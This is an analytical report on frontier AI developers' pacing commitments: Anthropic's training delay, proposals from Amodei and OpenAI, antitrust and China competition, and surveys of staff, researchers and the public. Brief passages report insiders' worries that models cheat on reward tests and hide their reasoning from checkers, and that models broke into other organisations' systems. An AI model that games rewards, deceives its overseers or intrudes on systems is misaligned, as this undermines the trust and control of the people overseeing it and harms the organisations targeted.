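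Anthropic also adopted a rule that may matter more if it lasts. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research on making later models more capable, though safety work is exempt. This wait would probably overlap with testing that has to happen anyway. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. Anthropic's recent Opus models came out 42 to 111 days apart, so a 90-day wait would often last until the next model was nearly ready.

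Amodei proposes five principles for a law: the waiting period, risk assessments, compulsory testing, embedded evaluators, and a way to limit the pace of the frontier. A law could limit the pace by capping the computing power that developers use to improve capabilities, much like the common rule in Gan's model. Amodei prefers to block models that pass a set level of capability without matching safeguards. That would tie the pace to the state of safety research, but someone would have to measure both the capabilities and the safeguards.

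Altman and Brockman published their own proposal the same day. They want limits on how far AI may surpass people, and they want developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate before passing each threshold. The limits could rise as safety methods improve. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* explains that common standards would keep careful developers from falling behind careless ones. OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, like a player in a stag hunt who can't tell what the other player will do.

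To define the thresholds, they suggest using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that typically gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. OpenAI will publish its own results over time, although this could help competitors. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that developers calculate perplexity in different ways. It is also a poor measure of the abilities that a model gains from reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming.

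The proposal sets no numerical limit or timetable and names no body to enforce it. Altman and Brockman went further than most companies in one respect, writing that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that made humanity lose control of its future, but nobody outside OpenAI could tell when that promise required the company to stop. Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026) reports that they think no frontier developer should accept building a system that would take away that control.

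### Whether the listing changed Anthropic's incentives

Anthropic had already decided on a delay when it sold shares to the public, so the listing can't have caused that decision. The company kept to it afterwards, but eleven days is too short to show that shareholders have no influence. The founders and the trust still control the company, and the money from the sale makes it less dependent on next quarter's revenue. But Anthropic still has to finance hundreds of billions of dollars of computing, and a lower share price would make raising more money expensive.

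Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% to $106.45 on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise added about $190 billion to the company's value, but it doesn't show that investors rewarded restraint. MSCI, which compiles share indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, so funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares. The shares had also fallen steeply the week before, and investors already knew of a delay from the prospectus.

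Tech Trenches makes the more damaging point that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. The delay was probably real, because a false statement in a prospectus would expose the company to lawsuits. But Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough to end the delay. A better test would come in January if the safety work were unfinished and a rival had just released a stronger model. An embedded evaluator could then report whether Anthropic applied the standard it had set before the delay.

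### Antitrust law and the US government

American law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell, though a company may slow down on its own. In September, paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (Musk's AI business, formerly xAI) and Google, claiming that the four had coordinated to slow AI development. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported the suit on 21 September, and there appear to be no public reports of a ruling since. Public endorsements of an essay are weak evidence of an agreement, especially when two of the companies released major models within weeks. A private deal to delay training would carry much more legal risk.

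The kind of agreement that would give developers the most confidence in one another is also the riskiest for them to make under antitrust law. Amodei says some forms of coordination will need government support for this reason. Altman thinks companies can begin without an antitrust exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for one "a ruse". If Congress set the same limit for every company by law, the companies would avoid the problem because they would not need an agreement with each other.

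President Trump opposed a slowdown. He said the United States had to stay ahead of China because "whoever wins AI, wins", according to Business Today's *No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness*. Some legislators wanted to act, and Senator Bernie Sanders pushed for a mandatory pause, but Congress had passed no such law by the end of November.

Asking for regulation can hurt a developer. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές* reports that Anthropic warns investors its public positions on safety could lead to investigations, selective enforcement, lost government contracts and unfavourable visa decisions for its staff. The Pentagon had already labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its tools in some offensive operations. If a government punishes developers for supporting restraint, it weakens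 their incentive to hold back rather than race.

### Developers that kept going

Google's conduct is the most important test of how much the September endorsements meant. Hassabis supported the direction, and on 30 November he backed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. But Google kept releasing frontier models, and Logan Kilpatrick, a manager there, said in September that the company was seeing early signs of AI improving itself. Google announced no comparable delay, though the releases alone don't show that it neglected safety, since it could have finished the tests in time.

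Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied in September that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. A company can hold back a faulty product in this way and still reject any limit on how fast it develops the next one.

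Customers can also turn to open-weight models, whose developers have not promised to slow down. Yeni Safak cites an Epoch AI estimate that the best open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months. The Chinese company Moonshot sells access to its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. If frontier developers paused for four months and open-weight developers kept their pace, customers would have little reason to pay more for a closed model.

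### Competition with China

Amodei rejects a complete pause mainly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In his September essay he accepted that American developers can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, which he estimated in November at six to twelve months. But he had also written that "an extra year or two" would greatly reduce the danger. That extra time is one to four times as long as the lead he estimated.

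Amodei proposes two ways to close this gap. One is to widen the lead by denying China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment and by preventing Chinese companies from copying American models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes these measures. The other is to slow down together. In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. He thinks both approaches are possible, but they conflict, because a country under technological pressure has less reason to trust the one applying it.

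Mowshowitz believes the United States has more room to slow down. A Chinese developer that can catch up by learning from American models may be unable to advance much beyond them by itself. If he is right, an American slowdown would also slow Chinese developers once they had caught up. But Chinese developers have also made advances of their own. In ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, Amodei said in early 2025 that DeepSeek's work contained important innovations, although he thought people had overreacted to it.

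It isn't clear that China is racing for the same goal. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets for how widely people and businesses use AI, which is a different aim from reaching AGI first. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has named AGI as his goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in 2025 that his company aimed for artificial superintelligence. Published plans also can't rule out a secret programme, but American officials in the 1940s and 1950s made expensive mistakes by assuming the worst about their rivals.

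The answer matters more for an agreement than for a long American pause. Even if Chinese companies only wanted to sell good models, they would overtake American companies that had paused, as long as they could advance without copying them. But a Chinese government that cared mostly about using AI would give up less by accepting a limit on the most dangerous systems, so it might be easier to bargain with. In September, Berkowitz saw no sign that anyone in China shared the American executives' second thoughts.

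### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using "fear-mongering" to pursue regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules of their industry to suit themselves. After Amodei's September 2026 essay, Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, saying that a refusal would confirm his suspicion. In November, as co-chair of the president's science and technology council, he said that large developers could absorb the fixed costs of the rules Amodei proposed, but the makers of many small, specialised models could not.

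Compliance would take a larger share of a small company's revenue, which supports his argument. A cost of $100 million a year would be about 0.15% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace, but 10% of the revenue of a company that earned $1 billion. However, Amodei's proposed law would apply only to developers at or near the frontier, where training already costs billions of dollars, so it would burden well-funded challengers but exempt most small developers. If the waiting period covered only models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's own rule does, it would favour challengers, who could use their new models at once while the leader waited.

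Others doubt that the companies are pretending. The technology journalist Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark sincerely feared the technology. The economist Alex Tabarrok argues that real capture usually happens slowly and out of sight, whereas people are debating AI rules in public. Neither argument rules out capture, because sincere people can still write rules that favour their company, and lobbyists can work privately while their chief executive publishes essays.

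In October a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress became public. Tech Trenches reports that the bill would have let only the Commerce Department ask a court to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have overridden some state safety rules. Six weeks later, Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further than federal law. Anthropic had promised in the meantime to revise the provision on state rules, so the change could be a response to criticism, or the draft could show what the company will accept when it faces less public scrutiny.

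Anthropic's delay partly meets Sacks's challenge, since the company acted before any law required it to. Backing a specific bill that could stop its own next model would be stronger evidence against capture. By 30 November, Amodei had not named a bill for the speed limit or a legislator to sponsor one.

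## What developers' staff, experts and the public say

More than a thousand employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter published on 28 July, six weeks before Amodei's first essay on pacing. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. They write that AI may soon automate AI research, that its abilities could then grow beyond people's control, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

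The signatories do not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. Later descriptions were stronger. In September the television station KEYT described the letter as urging the government to regulate the technology and slow its pace, whereas the letter asks only for the ability to slow it.

### How many employees signed

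The letter launched with 1,134 signatures, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The programmer Simon Willison counted 1,324 a few days later, and the total eventually reached 1,386. A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved on launch day, in *Pacing the Frontier*, shows 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Almost a quarter of all signatories were anonymous.

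Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, so roughly 10% of its staff had signed by the end of the first day. If its share of the signatures stayed the same as the total grew, about 12% eventually signed. The true shares are slightly higher, because Anthropic was smaller in July. If OpenAI had a similar number of employees, about 6% of them signed at launch. The figure for Google and Meta is around 0.1%, but most of their employees do not work on AI.

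The 88% of Anthropic's staff who did not sign may still have agreed with the letter, since some may not have seen it and others may avoid petitions. But signing it was easier than signing a protest against management. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the text. Anthropic employees who signed were agreeing with their boss, which may help explain why nearly half the signatures came from Anthropic.

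Signatories disagreed widely about speed in the comments they left beside their names. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, feared every path without a negotiated slowdown soon. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet but wanted the option to slow down. Danny Sawyer, a research scientist at Google, thought that pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a planned attempt would be better than one improvised in a crisis. Drago, who had argued, against Mechanize, that full automation is not inevitable, signed as an employee of the AI company Thinking Machines. He warned that many proposals for a pause would concentrate power.

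Several signatories made their support depend on what others did. "We can't do this unless everyone does," wrote Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead and avoid slowing down while competitors advanced. Both positions fit a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is each player's best choice only if the others cooperate too. The letter is therefore good evidence that many employees want a way to slow down together, but it provides almost no evidence that they want their own company to go first.

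It may still have made a joint slowdown a little easier. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote that coordination becomes possible once people at every company, in China as well as the United States, see that the others also want to slow down. In the stag hunt, this would raise each side's trust in the other. But executives and governments make the choices that matter most, and almost all the signatories worked for American companies.

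### Employees who want training stopped

Some staff went further after Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had signed the letter, resigned publicly in September. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) drew on interviews with a dozen employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. Six of them said some AI workers were urging top executives to pause development until proper safeguards existed. Employees had also begun to organise across companies in a group called the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff.

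On 24 November Axios reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic doubted whether their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Axios cited more than two dozen sources familiar with internal discussions, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Some of these insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training halted. Their main worries were that reinforcement learning can teach a model to cheat on the tests that earn it rewards, and that the most advanced models increasingly hid their reasoning or gave explanations meant to satisfy the people checking them.

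Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* reports that some staff felt executives no longer appreciated how severe the risks were, and feared they would put profit first. Anthropic replied that it might hold back "even when it costs us", and OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases.

IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* points out that the employees are not named. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many of the two dozen worked on the models in question, or how many wanted a halt. Even if all of them were current Anthropic employees, they would make up only about half a per cent of its staff. Alarmed employees also have more reason to talk to a reporter than contented ones. The many articles that followed add little confirmation because they repeat the same report. Ya Libnan notes that Amodei later confirmed part of it when he announced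 that Anthropic had delayed its next model. However, the delay was six weeks, which is much less than a halt.

The November reporting shows that some people with inside knowledge want training to stop, but not whether they are 1% of the staff or 40%. Someone outside the companies could find out by surveying all technical employees anonymously. The survey would need separate questions on whether employees want their own company to stop now, whether they want it to stop if its main rivals do, and whether they want only the ability to stop later.

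### What employees have to lose

Anthropic's staff have an unusually large financial interest in the company's value. The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires* reports that holders of its share options had paper gains of $119 billion at the end of September. A 10% fall in the share price would erase about $12 billion of that. Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* reports an estimate by the marketplace Hill that 96% of employees hold shares or options worth more than $1 million. The research firm Sacra gives a much lower estimate, that about 2,800 current and former employees have at least $1 million in vested equity before tax. Reuters could not verify either figure, and the prospectus does not show how the wealth is divided.

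In November, most of this wealth still depended on the share price, because employees could sell only 10% of their holdings when trading began and up to another 35% after the annual results. An employee who asks Anthropic to stop training could become much poorer if the company agreed, which makes the request more believable. Coxon gave up more than most, since he left two months before any of his equity vested, as he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

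Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that critics see self-interest in such warnings, which they say raise the companies' valuations and invite rules that favour established developers. Self-interest is a more plausible motive for seeking a joint slowdown than a halt at one company, because a limit on every developer could protect a leader's position and would cost shareholders less than falling behind alone. Employees' financial stakes therefore give them a reason to prefer a joint slowdown, which is what most of them ask for. This doesn't show that money is their motive, because someone who cared only about safety might also think that stopping alone would achieve little.

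### Surveys of AI researchers

In late 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. One question was what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. This is the most useful expert survey because respondents were told to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally.

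| Preferred rate of progress | Share of researchers |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 5% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% |
| Current speed | 27% |
| Somewhat faster | 23% |
| Much faster | 16% |

Slightly more researchers wanted faster progress (38%) than slower (35%). The question removed any danger of falling behind, so rivalry can't explain why nearly two thirds did not choose a slower pace. A common rule would solve the coordination problem for people who want to slow down, but many of these researchers didn't want to.

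The answers date from 2023, which is old for this field. A researcher who was happy with the "current speed" then might want developers to slow down now. Only about 15% of those contacted took part, and most respondents did not work for frontier developers.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, mostly academics, in March 2025. About 70% opposed a halt to research aimed at AGI that would last until there was a way to keep such systems fully under control. However, 77% gave priority to AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over the direct pursuit of AGI. Few technologies can be kept fully under control, so a researcher could reject a halt on those terms and still favour a slower pace.

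The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel is less useful here because the institute mainly asks the experts what they think will happen, and they can forecast fast progress whether or not they welcome it.

### Public polls and their wording

The public favours caution much more than the researchers in the AI Impacts survey do. The table lists polls in which Americans chose, in some form, between speed and restraint.

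| Poll | Sample and date | Cautious answer | Opposite answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | About 2,400 adults, April 2023 | Support a pause on AI research: 51% | Oppose it: 25% |
| AI Policy Institute and YouGov | 1,001 voters, July 2023 | Slow AI development down: 72% | Speed it up: 8% |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,040 people, June 2024 | Use America's lead to enforce safety limits on every country: 50% | Build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China: 23% |
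| Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project | 3,128 adults, April–May 2025 | Keep rules on safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly: 80% | Develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules: 9% |
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 adults, September–October 2025 | No superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or never: 64% | Fast development with little regulation: 5% |

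The cautious answer was the most common in every poll, but its share ranged from 50% to 80%. "Slow down" could mean a small change, while a pause is a specific act that more people oppose. Gallup combined safety and data security in one answer, so someone worried only about privacy would have picked the same answer as someone worried about extinction. The polls' samples and dates also differ, so wording can't account for all of the variation.

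The AI Policy Institute's 2024 poll allows a better comparison because the same people answered two questions about international competition. In the first, about 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a careful, controlled approach over moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. The pollsters described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries. The second question named China as the rival to outpace, and only 50% chose restrictions. Under that cautious option, the United States would use its lead to restrain everyone else, so choosing it did not mean choosing to fall behind.

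Gallup's respondents also wanted both safety and an American lead. About four in five thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and roughly the same share accepted slower development for the sake of safety rules, so many people must have given both answers. We can't tell from these answers what they would give up if the United States could not have both.

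British answers also vary with the wording. In January 2025, YouGov polled 2,344 British adults for the campaign group ControlAI. Of these, 87% supported a law requiring developers to prove that their systems are safe before release, and 60% supported a ban on developing AI smarter than people. Some who want proof of safety evidently expect developers to be able to provide it.

ControlAI, the AI Policy Institute and the Future of Life Institute all campaign for stricter rules, and a sponsor can choose questions that suit its cause. Gallup's poll is a useful check because its partner, the Special Competitive Studies Project, works to keep the United States ahead in technology, yet the poll found the largest majority for caution of the American polls in the table. All of these polls predate the security incidents of 2026, which may have changed opinions.

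A better poll would ask each respondent one of three questions, chosen at random: whether the United States should slow AI development if China agrees to do the same, whether it should do so even if China does not agree, or whether it should do so, with no mention of China. The difference in support between the first two would measure how much support depends on China's agreement.

Petitions can't replace such polls, because only people who agree have a reason to sign. The AI Safety Newsletter reports that more than 50,000 people signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. That number is equivalent to about 0.02% of American adults.

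### How opinions reach a developer

Opinions can affect developers through the law, but people give nothing up by telling a pollster that AI should slow down, and politicians are unlikely to lose the votes of people who care more about prices or healthcare. After the November report, several Democrats in Congress called for urgent oversight of AI developers, but by the end of the month Congress had passed no law to slow the developers.

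Employees have more direct power because developers need them. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 staff, who had been offered jobs by Microsoft, threatened to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. He was back within days. *Pacing the Frontier* contained no threat and directed its request to the government. A walkout over safety would also be harder to sustain, because employees who moved to a rival would speed up its work, and those who left the industry would give up any unvested shares. So far recruitment doesn't seem to have suffered much, since Anthropic's workforce grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026.

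Customers could also respond to a developer that moves too fast by buying elsewhere, but Anthropic's accounts show little sign of this. Its revenue grew by 47% in the quarter in which its staff signed the letter, Coxon resigned and the company admitted that its models had broken into other organisations' systems. Most of that revenue comes from businesses, whose managers may well say in polls that AI is moving too fast but still buy the newest model because their competitors have it.
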